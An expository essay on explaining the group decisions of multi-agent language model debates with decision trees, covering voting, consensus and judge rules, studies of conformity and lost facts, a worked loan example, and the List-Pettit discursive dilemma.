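# Explaining the decisions of several language model agents with decision trees

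## How several language model agents reach one decision

A large language model is a program that takes a prompt and continues the text piece by piece to produce an answer. Since 2023 researchers have given several such models, or several copies of one model, the same question, let them read each other's answers, and then drawn a single answer from the group. This is usually called multi-agent debate. Researchers hope that, as on a committee or medical board, one member may catch another's mistake. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of the method, 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although the search ended in July 2025. Most test general knowledge or mathematics. Others deal with medical diagnosis, phishing, hate speech and the prediction of deaths from health records, where the people affected may well want to know why the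 system decided as it did. A decision tree, a branching diagram of questions, answers and outcomes, is one way to explain the decision to them.

In this setting, an agent is one instance of a language model with its own prompt or role. It reads the case and the other agents' messages, and writes messages of its own. Much of the literature also requires planning, memory and tool use, but a group decision needs none of these. The agents are often similar. In about four fifths of the 151 set-ups that Motger and colleagues counted, all agents in a debate ran on the same underlying model, and in just over half no agent had any persona beyond the task prompt. Two agents with the same model and no persona differ mainly by chance, since a language model usually picks its words with some randomness and can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

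An agent's trace is the reasoning it writes on the way to its answer. A message normally contains both the trace and the answer. In a debate round, each agent reads earlier messages and writes a new one. When the discussion ends, a decision rule, such as a majority vote, turns the agents' answers into one output.

### The two stages

Write x for the case, N for the number of agents and R for the number of debate rounds. The whole process then has two stages, an exchange of messages and an aggregation:

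```
m_i(0) = f_i(x)
m_i(r) = f_i(x, M_i(r-1))      for r = 1, ..., R
y      = g(a_1, ..., a_N)
```

Here f_i is agent i, which turns what it reads into a message m_i. M_i(r-1) is the set of messages from the previous round that agent i can see. In most systems this includes every agent's message, but some restrict it to those of a few neighbours to save computation. The answer in agent i's last message is a_i, the decision rule is g, and the output is y. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the process in nearly this form, with all agents writing at once. In other systems the agents take turns, and the first to write can steer the others.

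With R = 0, the agents answer independently and only the rule combines their answers. Choi and colleagues used this case to measure how much discussion contributes, running five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single agent answered 72.1% of questions correctly on average, a majority vote over five independent answers reached 76.9%, and the best of nine debate settings reached 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate beat voting on some individual benchmarks, but most of the gain over a single agent came from taking a majority vote over independent answers.

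They explain this with a mathematical model in which an agent's leaning is a set of weights on the possible answers. Each round adds one unit of weight to an answer for every agent in view who gave it. If all agents lean 60% towards the correct answer, then on average 60% of the new weight also goes to that answer, so the expected leaning after the round is still 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. In this model, debate therefore has no expected effect on correctness, although it can still flip any particular case in either direction. Only the count of answers changes the weights, so a good argument from one agent counts for no more than a bare assertion. This is a gap in the model, because someone explaining the decision of real agents would want to know whether they respond to arguments.

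### Votes, consensus and judges

Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems use a majority vote, consensus or a judge to reach a decision. Among the 97 set-ups for which Motger and colleagues could identify the decision rule, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% used consensus. A judge or similar agent made the final decision in 39.1% of all 151 set-ups. Most other rules are arithmetic, such as adding up scores or averaging numerical answers.

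A majority vote returns the answer that the most agents gave. Designers like an odd number of agents because it prevents ties when there are two possible answers. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested four variants, in which each agent votes for one solution, ranks all proposed solutions, approves any number of them, or divides up to 25 points among them. Other systems weight each vote by the agent's reported confidence.

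Under a consensus rule, the agents keep talking until all of them, or a set share of them, give the same answer, though their reasons may still be quite different. In the experiments of Kaesberg and colleagues, each agent states whether it agrees with the message before it, and the discussion stops once enough agents in a row have agreed. They tested thresholds of more than 50%, more than 66%, and all agents. Definitions of consensus vary. Tillmann uses the word only for cases where nobody disagrees, while *ARLArena* (2026) describes a debate that ends in "consensus" as soon as more than half of the agents give the same solution. Others would call this a majority vote that agents repeat until it succeeds.

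A judge is a further model that reads the discussion and decides. In the version that Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, tested, the agents talk for three rounds and each writes a final solution, after which a new, neutral agent reads all the solutions and writes an answer of its own. Nothing forces that answer to match any of the agents' answers. The formula above also needs a change here, because the judge reads messages and not just answers:

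```
y = g(x, m_1(R), ..., m_N(R))
```

This difference matters for explaining the decision. In a vote, an agent's final trace can affect the output only through its answer, so two agents that vote the same way are interchangeable at that point, regardless of how well they reasoned. With a judge, the wording of a trace can affect the result directly. Irrelevant factors can too, such as the order in which the judge reads the solutions, a known source of bias in models used as judges.

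Every rule also needs a fallback for when it produces no decision, and fallbacks are used more often than one might expect. In the *ARLArena* procedure, if no majority has formed by the last round, the system draws its output at random from the final answers. In the experiments of Kaesberg and colleagues, if a vote is still tied at the round limit, the system uses the first agent's solution. Under approval voting, the agents approved nearly everything, which produced so many ties that 59% of discussions on one benchmark reached the limit without a decision. In those cases, the output is explained by which agent happened to come first.

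When agents answer in free text, the system also needs a way to decide whether two answers are the same. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses another model for this, with instructions to accept spelling variants and abbreviations but to reject a different date, number or name. If the agents have not agreed, a moderator model picks the most likely answer. If the agents can only choose "approve" or "refuse", their answers can be compared directly, though the agents may still disagree.

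### How much the rule changes the result

To measure this, Kaesberg and colleagues changed only the decision rule. Three agents, each with a model-generated expert persona, discussed questions from six benchmarks. Three mainly test knowledge: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and GPQA (science questions written by domain experts). The other three mainly test reasoning: SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension, where some questions have no answer in the text), StrategyQA (questions that take several steps) and MuSR (long murder mysteries). The agents ran on Llama 3, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over the voting rules, excluding approval voting, and over the three consensus rules.

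| Benchmark | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

In the main result, which comes from the 8B model, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 percentage points on reasoning tasks, and consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on knowledge tasks. Much of the reasoning gap comes from MuSR, where voting led by 26.4 points. Kaesberg warns in his thesis that the 8B model had trouble following the prompt on MuSR under consensus, and a single agent without any discussion scored just as badly there. The 70B model had no such trouble, and consensus led by 1.3 points on MuSR. On average, with the 70B model, voting led by 4.4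 points on reasoning tasks and consensus by 0.7 points on knowledge tasks.

One large gap remains when the model changes, with voting ahead of consensus by about 13 points on SQuAD 2.0. With the small model, this lead comes from the questions that have an answer. Consensus did better on those without one, and stricter thresholds did better still, apparently because several agents in a row have to accept a made-up answer before it gets through. The comparison also doesn't isolate the decision rule, because the amount of discussion differed too. Voting groups had to talk for three rounds before their first vote and took 3.38 rounds on average, while consensus groups took 1.42.

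Results in law are also mixed. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three agents decide whether given articles of Japanese law support a statement. Consensus beat voting by 3.7 and 3.4 points with two models of about 30 billion parameters, but voting beat consensus by 2.1 and 4.0 points with two 8B models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weaker models give in too quickly to whichever view comes first, so forcing them to agree spreads errors, whereas stronger models use each other's objections. This explanation is plausible, but four models and 264 questions are weak evidence for it, and some of the gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Results with a judge are no more consistent. In Kaesberg's tests on StrategyQA, a judge scored about five points below the voting average with the small model and beat every other rule with the large one.

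I would not rank the rules on this evidence, none of which comes from a frontier model of 2026.

Differences of a few points in either direction are common. Voting and consensus scored nearly the same on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions most resemble a decision to approve or refuse.

### A decision tree and a loan

An invented case will serve as the running example. A bank approves a loan only if the applicant's income suffices and her documents are sound. As a decision tree, the bank's policy looks like this:

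```
Does the income suffice?
|-- no  --> refuse
|-- yes --> Are the documents sound?
            |-- no  --> refuse
            |-- yes --> approve
```

Each question has one branch for each possible answer. A path starts at the top question, follows one branch at each question and ends in an outcome. This tree has three paths, two to a refusal and one to an approval. If the question about the documents came first, no outcome would change, but some applicants would follow a different path.

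Now three agents read the same application, and their final answers are these:

| Agent | Does the income suffice? | Are the documents sound? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | approve |
| B | yes | no | refuse |
| C | no | yes | refuse |

The system refuses the loan by a majority vote of 2 to 1, even though each question received two yes answers. Each agent applied the bank's policy correctly to its own answers. Agent C's path through the tree stops at the first question, so it does not show the agent's favourable view of the documents. Under other rules, the same three final answers could produce a different outcome. A unanimity rule would send the agents into another round. A rule that falls back to the first agent's answer would approve the loan if A came first, and a judge could approve or refuse it.

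The tree above describes the bank's policy. The group's decision needs a separate tree, which can be one of three kinds. A reasoning tree combines the agents' messages, so that steps shared by several traces form a common path and disagreements become branches. A surrogate tree is fitted to the system's past decisions to imitate them, and its fidelity is the share of cases on which its output matches the system's. An executed tree is one the system follows while it decides.

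The applicant who asks why the bank refused her loan may want to know any of three things. If she wants to know how the decision came about, the answer is that two of the three agents voted against her, which gives her nothing to act on. If she wants the grounds, B objected to her documents and C to her income, and neither objection had a majority. If she wants to know what would have changed the result, the vote would have gone 2 to 1 in her favour if either B had accepted her documents or C had accepted her income. Finding out whether a better payslip would have changed B's answer requires running the system again with that payslip.

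She may also doubt that the refusal was right, which is a question more about her income and documents than about the agents. Or she may be asking what caused B's "no". An explanation is faithful if it names the real cause in the system's computation. B's trace may not be faithful. For example, it may give a missing signature as the reason when the "no" came from the wording of B's role, or from a message by C that B had read one round earlier.

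## Agreement on an answer without agreement on reasons

Agents can agree in their public answers, their private judgements or their reasons. A vote or a consensus rule checks only whether the public answers match. Private judgements match when each agent gives the same answer after reading the case alone. Reasons match when the agents cite the same facts in their traces and get from them to the answer in the same way. In the loan case, agents B and C both voted to refuse, but B objected to the documents and C to the income.

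A private judgement here is the output f_i(x) in the notation above, not a belief that the agent keeps to itself. A final answer that differs from it is not necessarily a mistake, because debate is supposed to let agents change their answers. But it is wrong to present a unanimous vote as several separate judgements if the agents judged differently before they read each other's messages.

### Public answers and private judgements

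*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between agreement on an answer and agreement on reasons, using 480 invented cases from areas such as financial compliance, content moderation and hiring. Four agents with the same underlying model each choose to proceed, block, or defer the case for further review. In one case, a bank must decide on a $5 million transfer that passes through several new anonymous digital wallets. The client has complete paperwork but gives a vague explanation, and the benchmark's correct answer is to defer.

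Each agent first answers alone. In a separate run, it also reads comments attributed to the other agents, which lean towards a particular wrong answer without stating a vote. In the bank case, one comment points out that the client has supplied all the required documents. The agent then gives a public decision and guesses what the others privately think. All nine models that Sheshanarayana and colleagues tested did worse after the comments. Five of them show the range:

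| Model | Correct alone | Correct after comments | Group turned from right to wrong | Wrong guess about the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.7% | 66.0% | 9.8% | 66.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 77.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.9% | 64.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 43.3% | 67.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 47.3% | 55.6% |

The fourth column gives the share of cases in which at least three of the four agents were right alone and at most one was right after the comments. In one content moderation case, all four Qwen-2.5-32B agents chose to defer when alone. After the comments, all four publicly voted to proceed, and each guessed that the others privately wanted to proceed.

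The wrong guesses are weaker evidence against the agents than they seem. The comments come from a script, not from the agents whose private answers the guesses are scored against, and the prompt tells each agent to base its guess only on the comments. A wrong guess is therefore often a sensible reading of misleading text. The comments also contain arguments, and an agent may have changed its answer because of these rather than to follow the group. For most models, Sheshanarayana and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that any extra text causes errors. Qwen-2.5-7B picked the suggested wrong answer 11.6% of the time with neutral comments and 59.4% of the time with comments leaning toward that answer. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell from 72.8% to 57.2% with neutral comments, slightly more than with leaning ones.

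When the agents also saw each other's real private answers, Qwen-2.5-7B returned to 77.1%, which is a good reason to keep the first answers on record. The private answers were mostly right, and an agent could have copied them, so the result doesn't show that the agents had corrected false beliefs about each other. The same model chose the wrong answer 61.0% of the time when the prompt stated that a majority supported that answer.

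### The same answer by different routes

Agents may also keep the same answer from start to finish and still give different reasons for it. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, illustrate this with three agents that all recommend atropine for a patient whose slow heartbeat is causing symptoms. One agent says the drug stimulates beta-1 receptors, another says it blocks muscarinic receptors, and the third says it inhibits the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine. The three explanations are incompatible, and only the muscarinic one is right. The example is schematic, not a case from their data.

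For the data, they ran three agents on 500 questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and 499 from MedThink-Bench, whose questions have between three and ten options. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 72B, answered alone, read each other's answers once, and answered again. Wang and Yang then compared only agents that had voted for the majority answer. Their program splits each trace into steps and scores every step s of one agent against every step t of another:

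```
align(s, t)  = -1             if P(s contradicts t) > 0.7
             = cos(e_s, e_t)  otherwise

match(s, B)  = the highest align(s, t) over all steps t in trace B

score(A, B)  = 1/2 [ average of match(s, B) over the steps s in A
                   + average of match(t, A) over the steps t in B ]
```

A small classifier estimates the probability of a contradiction. The vectors e_s and e_t are embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The program averages the score over all pairs of agreeing agents and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Wang and Yang also report the average similarity of matched steps and the share of those steps that the classifier flags as contradictory.

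| Debate format and questions | Contradictions, before → after | Similarity, before → after | No majority, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MedQA | 0.104 → 0.035 | 0.801 → 0.787 | 15.2% |
| Ordinary, MedThink-Bench | 0.144 → 0.054 | 0.801 → 0.769 | 14.2% |
| Grounded, MedQA | 0.117 → 0.098 | 0.835 → 0.912 | 0.4% |
| Grounded, MedThink-Bench | 0.137 → 0.127 | 0.836 → 0.914 | 0.4% |

In ordinary debate, contradictions between agreeing agents fell by more than half, but their reasons became less alike. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. They suggest that agents under pressure to revise delete statements that conflict with those of other agents and do not replace them with shared ones. Accuracy barely changed. They propose the grounded format, described in the next part, as a remedy.

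The fall in contradictions is less certain than the other half of the finding. After ordinary debate, no two agents gave the same answer on about 15% of the questions, up from 0.4% on MedQA and 5.6% on MedThink-Bench. The comparison excludes these questions, which are probably the harder ones. If each of them counted as wholly contradictory, which is an extreme assumption, the contradiction rate on MedThink-Bench would rise to 0.188, above the 0.161 of a control group that never debated. If they had the control group's rate instead, the overall rate would be only 0.069. The combined score stays below the control group's under both assumptions, although the observed difference on MedQA is too small to distinguish from chance. On MedThink-Bench, the difference is 0.30 standard deviations with Qwen, and 1.32 in a smaller run of 100 questions with Llama 3.3 70B.

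A bigger worry is that the score mostly measures similar wording. Each step is matched with its best partner in the other trace, so a contradictory partner at -1 is passed over for almost any other step, and contradictions barely affect the total. The similarity of 0.769 in the table becomes 0.885 when rescaled, almost the same as the combined score of 0.881 for that cell. Wang and Yang also scored 30 pairs of agents that had chosen different answers. These pairs scored between 0.83 and 0.95, well inside the range of 0.76 to 0.98 for 50 pairs that agreed.

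Three medically trained raters judged those 50 agreeing pairs on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated with the score at only 0.26. Wang and Yang point out that the narrow range of scores limits how high this correlation can be. But even the third of pairs with the lowest scores received an average rating of 4.00, and a 4 in the guidelines means the same core reasoning and key facts. The sample mixes ordinary and grounded debates, so it may overstate how well reasons match in ordinary ones, but it suggests that agents who agree on a medical answer usually share their main reasons too.

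The exceptions are rarely as dramatic as the atropine example. Wang and Yang used fixed rules on the scores to sort the 50 lowest-scoring MedThink-Bench questions for which ordinary debate still produced the right answer. In 18, the agents gave different but compatible reasons. In 15, an agent had adopted the majority answer without writing any reasoning steps, and in another 15, one trace was more than twice as long as another. Only one case involved contradictory facts. An agent with an answer but no reasoning is hard to represent in a tree, because it adds a vote to the outcome but has no path leading there.

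### Claims, grounds and stances

The Grounded Debate Protocol changes only the prompts. An agent must write each reasoning step as a claim (a single statement that could be false) and a ground (a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim). In the debate round, it must also agree with, disagree with or extend the other agents' claims, and it must give a ground for any disagreement. An agent may change its answer only if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning or sees a more compelling ground, not merely because others disagree.

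In a worked example, a patient has a fasting blood glucose of 140 mg/dL on two occasions. In the ordinary debate, both agents choose metformin because it fits the "clinical picture", and each refers to the other's analysis. Under the protocol, one agent claims that the readings meet the criteria for type 2 diabetes and gives the threshold of 126 mg/dL on two occasions as its ground. A reader can check that ground and see whether the other agent accepts it.

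Similarity rose sharply under the protocol, as the table shows, and nearly every question produced a majority. Some of this follows from the format, because agents that must respond to every claim of the others will repeat their words, which raises a score based on similar wording. Wang and Yang removed the labels "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the text and the effect shrank by only 6 to 10%, but this didn't remove the repeated content. Repetition is less likely to raise a score based on reasoning steps written by medical experts. Agents that never debated covered 88.8% of those steps, compared with 80.2% for ordinary debate and 85.6% for grounded debate. The protocol therefore recovered most of what ordinary debate lost, but still covered fewer steps than no debate.

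Accuracy didn't improve either. With Qwen, it was 2.4 points lower than with independent voting on both question sets, and with Llama it was 6 points lower, though none of these differences is statistically significant.

The protocol may be more useful for auditing a decision than for improving it. Among the 50 lowest-scoring correct answers on MedThink-Bench, cases with contradictory facts rose from 1 to 15. In a MedQA question about shock from blood loss, two agents wrote that the resistance of the blood vessels falls, when it actually rises. Both corrected themselves within the same message and chose the right treatment. Wang and Yang think vague free text would have hidden such a slip more often. Separate claims with named grounds are also much easier to build a tree from than a paragraph. However, a named ground may not be what produced the agent's answer, and checking that requires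 tests of single agents.

### Facts that drop out of the discussion

Agents can also come to share reasons by dropping the ones they started with. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual facts through three rounds of discussion. They used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit, on which human judges had disagreed, and 1,044 contested public issues from news articles. GPT-5 broke each background text into at most 15 short facts, marked the ones that could change someone's opinion on the issue, and sorted the facts into four partial views of the case. Each agent received one of these views and an assigned starting position, yes or no. After every round, a model checked which facts still appeared in any agent's message.

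Before the discussion, the agents' messages contained nearly all the facts. After three rounds, between about 22% and 72% of the critical facts had disappeared from every agent's message, depending on the model, the topic and which agents could read each other's messages. GPT-4.1 lost the most. The prompt told the agents to keep their facts but also asked for a single paragraph, so some shortening was inevitable. A control run partly separates the effect of shortening from the effect of discussion. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their views on the news issues three times without reading each other's messages, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in discussion.

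The agents' positions converged over the same rounds. Wan and colleagues then asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would give someone a misleading picture of the original issue. When they counted every fact that at least one agent still mentioned, GPT-5 answered yes for 31.0% of the moral dilemmas after one round and 64.5% after three. For the news issues, the share rose from 33.9% to 58.4%. When they counted only the facts that all agents mentioned, the share was about 90% for the news issues and 97% for the dilemmas. These shares were just as high after the first round, so they are little evidence that continued discussion had an effect. Agents that start with different facts have few in common, and a handful of facts rarely gives a fair picture. An explanation of the group's decision based only on the facts all agents share could therefore mislead.

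GPT-5 did most of the judging, and human annotators matched its labels of critical facts only 77% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large gap between agents that talked and agents that did not.

When Wan and colleagues prompted the agents to be stubborn, the agents kept more varied positions but still lost facts at much the same rate. A group can evidently continue to disagree while losing the reasons for its disagreement.

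### When the agents share a model

The agents may converge partly because they share an underlying model. In the same experiments, the final majority answer matched the model's answer to the direct question in 59% to 76% of cases, even though the agents had started with different facts and assigned positions. If the shared model is part of the cause, two agents that agree may be closer to repeating one judgement than to making two independent ones.

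Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, tested what happens when the agents run on different models. Three agents debate a policy question, each arguing for one option. Seven evaluators then read the debate, and each ranks the options according to an assigned value, such as security, risk tolerance or simplicity, without seeing the others' rankings. Sela used two questions, one about child welfare and one about housing. Each was run 25 times with Mistral 7B in every role and 35 times with seven different models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 120 runs.

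First-choice concentration measures how much the seven evaluators agree. It is 100% when all of them prefer the same option and 14.3% when they split 3–2–2. When the evaluators used seven different models instead of a single one, it fell from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. Support for the leading option fell from about 5.6 of the 7 evaluators to 4.5 on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. The winning housing policy also changed. Expanding public housing won 23 of the 25 runs with a single model, but with seven models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12, deregulation won 3, and 5 were tied.

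The assigned values were the same in both set-ups, so explaining the 23 wins only by values such as security and pragmatism would have left out the effect of the shared model. It is unclear how far this generalises. Mistral 7B is the only model that Sela tried on its own, and another might have produced more varied votes. Weak models may also spread their votes because they rank erratically. Three of the seven evaluators had security as their value. Sela also cites earlier work in which mixing models did not reduce convergence on questions with a correct answer.

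A mixed group does not necessarily agree for the right reasons either. Sela had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned value. Among pairs of evaluators whose values should conflict, 21.0% on child welfare agreed while both argued from their own values. Another 21.0% agreed while at least one of them did not, which Sela calls suspect agreement. On housing the figures were 10.5% and 7.6%. So even with different models, close to half of these agreements were suspect.

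Mixing models does less to preserve facts. In a test by Wan and colleagues, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts on the news issues. Fully connected groups of a single model kept 32.2% (GPT-4.1), 64.8% (Gemini 3) and 71.5% (Qwen 3.5). These average 56%, so the mixed group did about as well as one would expect from its members. Wan and colleagues, however, read its result as a sign that diversity slows the loss of facts.

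### A tree of the final round

It is hard to combine the agents' last messages into a single tree, as the atropine example shows. If the tree keeps only what all three agents share, it runs from the slow heartbeat to the drug and leaves out how the drug works. If it puts all the stated steps on one path, the path contains three incompatible mechanisms and matches no agent's reasoning. A tree with three separate branches that end in the same outcome would be accurate, but it would not give a single reason for the group's decision.

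When agents' reasons are compatible, it is harder to notice that a path combines reasons from different agents. In the loan case, a path that lists both objections reads like one coherent argument for refusal. Each step is a real quotation from one of the agents, but no agent raised both objections.

The last messages may also lack the facts that first persuaded the agents, and they don't show which agents would have answered differently alone. In the content moderation case, the final answers show four votes to proceed but not that all four agents had first chosen to defer. Recovering this information requires the first answers and traces as well as the last ones, and some record of minority views. At a minimum, the tree can label each step with the agents who wrote it and the round they wrote it in, so readers can see where a path combines reasons from different agents.

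## Explaining a decision that the agents did not agree on

Here are the three agents' answers in the loan case again, with a row of majority answers added:

| Agent | Does the income suffice? | Are the documents sound? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If we follow the majority answers through the bank's tree, we reach "approve", which doesn't explain the refusal. Only agent A belongs to both majorities.

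Lawyers call this pattern the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, treat it as a problem for any group that has to answer connected questions, and call it a discursive dilemma. In their first example, a court of three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it. The judges' opinions follow the pattern in the table. The defendant is not liable if the court votes directly on the verdict, but he is liable if it votes separately on the contract and the breach and derives the verdict from the results.

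The loan system decides by counting the agents' verdicts. If it had instead counted their answers to each of the two questions separately, it would have approved the loan. The refusal is therefore partly due to a design choice that does not appear in any of the agents' messages.

The problem can arise even when everyone agrees on the outcome. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They all think this is right only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these points and accepts the other two. All three therefore vote no, although each point has a 2 to 1 majority in its favour.

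### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that other ways of counting can't fully solve this. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge two basic statements, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. In the loan case, P is "the income suffices", Q is "the documents are sound", and the bank's policy makes "P and Q" equivalent to approval. Each person's judgements are complete (for every statement, the person accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts whatever follows from the accepted statements). An aggregation function takes everyone's judgements and returns one set of judgements for the group. The theorem places three conditions on it:

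- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and closed individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it gives the same result if two people swap their judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for all statements.

No function that meets these conditions always gives the group complete, consistent and closed judgements.

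For three agents, the loan case is all the proof needs. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters. Two agents accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not (P and Q)". The group must therefore accept all three statements or none of them:

```
accept all three:   P and Q follows from P and from Q,
                    but the group accepts not-(P and Q)   -> inconsistent

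accept none:        the group rejects not-(P and Q),
                    so completeness requires P and Q;
                    P follows from it, but the group
                    rejects P                             -> not closed
```

For larger odd groups, the proof adds pairs of people with opposite views, whose votes cancel out. In even-sized groups, the votes can split equally between "P and Q" and its negation, so the function has to accept both or neither.

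A program that draws one tree for the group by assigning the group an answer to each question is an aggregation function. If it treats all agents alike and all questions alike, some combinations of the agents' answers will produce a tree that has gaps or contradicts itself. Adding agents doesn't prevent this. Making each agent more careful doesn't either, because the theorem already assumes that every agent is perfectly coherent.

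The group's decision can still be explained despite the theorem. "Two of the three agents voted to refuse" fully explains how the votes produced the refusal, and it requires no group opinion about the documents. The loan system never computed such an opinion, and the contradiction appears only when someone adds one afterwards. The theorem does not show whether the refusal was right or what caused the agents' votes, so a coherent tree can still be wrong about why B voted no. The theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements, so it does not apply to a system that averages the agents' degrees of confidence.

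Not every disagreement produces a contradiction. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the paradox disappears when the individual judgements are unidimensionally aligned, which means that the people can be placed in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. No such line exists for A, B and C. But if C had doubted the documents as well as the income, the order A, B, C would work. The majority answers would then be those of B, the agent in the middle, and the tree would run from sufficient income through unsound documents to a refusal. Whenever an odd number of agents can be ordered this way, the majority answers are those of the middle agent, who is in the majority on every statement.

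When the agents do not line up, getting a single set of group answers means giving up something else. List and Pettit describe several ways to do this. If one member settles the group's judgements, the judgements are coherent but the members no longer count equally. If the group votes only on P and Q and derives the rest, the loan tree is coherent but ends in an approval that never happened. Another option is to start from the refusal and overrule the majority on one of the questions, but the votes give no reason to overrule it on the documents rather than the income.

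Another option is for the group to endorse only statements that a large enough majority accepts. With k statements, requiring more than (k-1)/k of the members to accept each one guarantees consistency. The loan case has three statements, so the threshold is more than two thirds, which for three agents means all of them. The three agents don't all agree on any statement, so the tree would be empty.

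### Why the agents answered, and why the rule chose

It helps to divide the question "why this output?" into two. One part asks why each agent gave its answer a_i. The other asks why the decision rule g turned those answers into y. For the loan, the second part has its own small tree:

```
Did at least two of the three agents vote to refuse?
|-- yes --> refuse
|-- no  --> approve
```

This tree is exact because the system applies this test. The reasons of B and C belong to the other part of the explanation, which is much less certain because it relies on what the agents wrote about themselves. Keeping the parts separate stops readers from assuming that the agents' stated reasons are as certain as the vote count.

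The division helps less when a judge decides, because the judge is a language model and explaining the decision rule becomes as hard as explaining an agent. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, object that both majority votes and model judges can produce an answer without showing which evidence supports it or why opposing claims lost. The objection fits judges better than votes, because a judge may have rejected A's view of the documents for a reason it did not report. In a majority vote, A's view is never assessed, and A loses only because B and C outnumber it.

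### A rule under which the minority can win

Some rules take more explaining than a vote. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, propose a debate format that doesn't aim for consensus and doesn't count final answers. A program scores every answer that any agent gave in any round. An answer gains points when an agent gives it first, switches to it or keeps it, and loses points when an agent abandons it. Later rounds count for less, because Cui and colleagues expect agents to conform more as they read more of each other's messages. With their weights, the scoring works like this:

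```
f = 1 / (k + 1)                       in round k = 0, 1, ..., R

first answer (k = 0):                 answer      + 20 f
agent changes its answer (k > 0):     old answer  - 25 f
                                      new answer  + 30 f
agent keeps its answer (k > 0):       answer      + 20 f
```

The answer with the highest total wins, and the program breaks ties at random.

Suppose that three agents read another loan application and all begin with "refuse". After one round of debate, A and B have switched to "approve" and C has not:

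| Event | Refuse | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| Three first answers, f = 1 | +60 | |
| A switches, f = 1/2 | -12.5 | +15 |
| B switches, f = 1/2 | -12.5 | +15 |
| C keeps its answer, f = 1/2 | +10 | |
| Total | 45 | 30 |

The system refuses the loan although two of the three agents now favour it. A majority vote on the final answers would have approved it.

The weights make a unanimous initial answer very hard to overturn, which is slightly odd for a method that treats a change of mind as a sign that the agent has found a better answer. If N agents begin with the same answer and s of them switch to the same alternative in the only debate round, the original answer scores 30N - 22.5s and the alternative scores 15s, so the alternative wins only if more than four fifths of the agents switch. With five agents and four switches, both answers score 60 and the program picks one at random.

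The length of the debate can also change the decision. Suppose the loan debate continues and no agent changes its answer again after the first round. "Refuse" still leads by 51.7 to 43.3 after the second round and by 56.7 to 53.3 after the third, but "approve" leads by 61.3 to 60.7 after the fourth. The applicant would then get her loan because the debate ran for longer.

The decision rule can still be explained exactly, because the calculation takes place outside the language models and every term belongs to a particular agent and round. The choice of weights is harder to defend. Cui and colleagues derived one set from their analysis of how debates work and did not have the budget to try others. If the rule deducted 45 points instead of 25 when an agent abandoned an answer, "approve" would have won the example by 30 to 25, and there is no very satisfying reason to give an applicant for choosing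 25.

The rule seems to use information that is lost in a final vote. With one round of debate, replacing the majority vote with the score raised average accuracy across eight benchmarks from 54.1% to 61.4% in ordinary debates, and from 55.7% to 64.4% in debates where the prompt warned agents against following the majority. Most benchmarks were samples of 80 questions with four agents, so some of the gain may come from breaking two-to-two ties that a vote leaves to chance.

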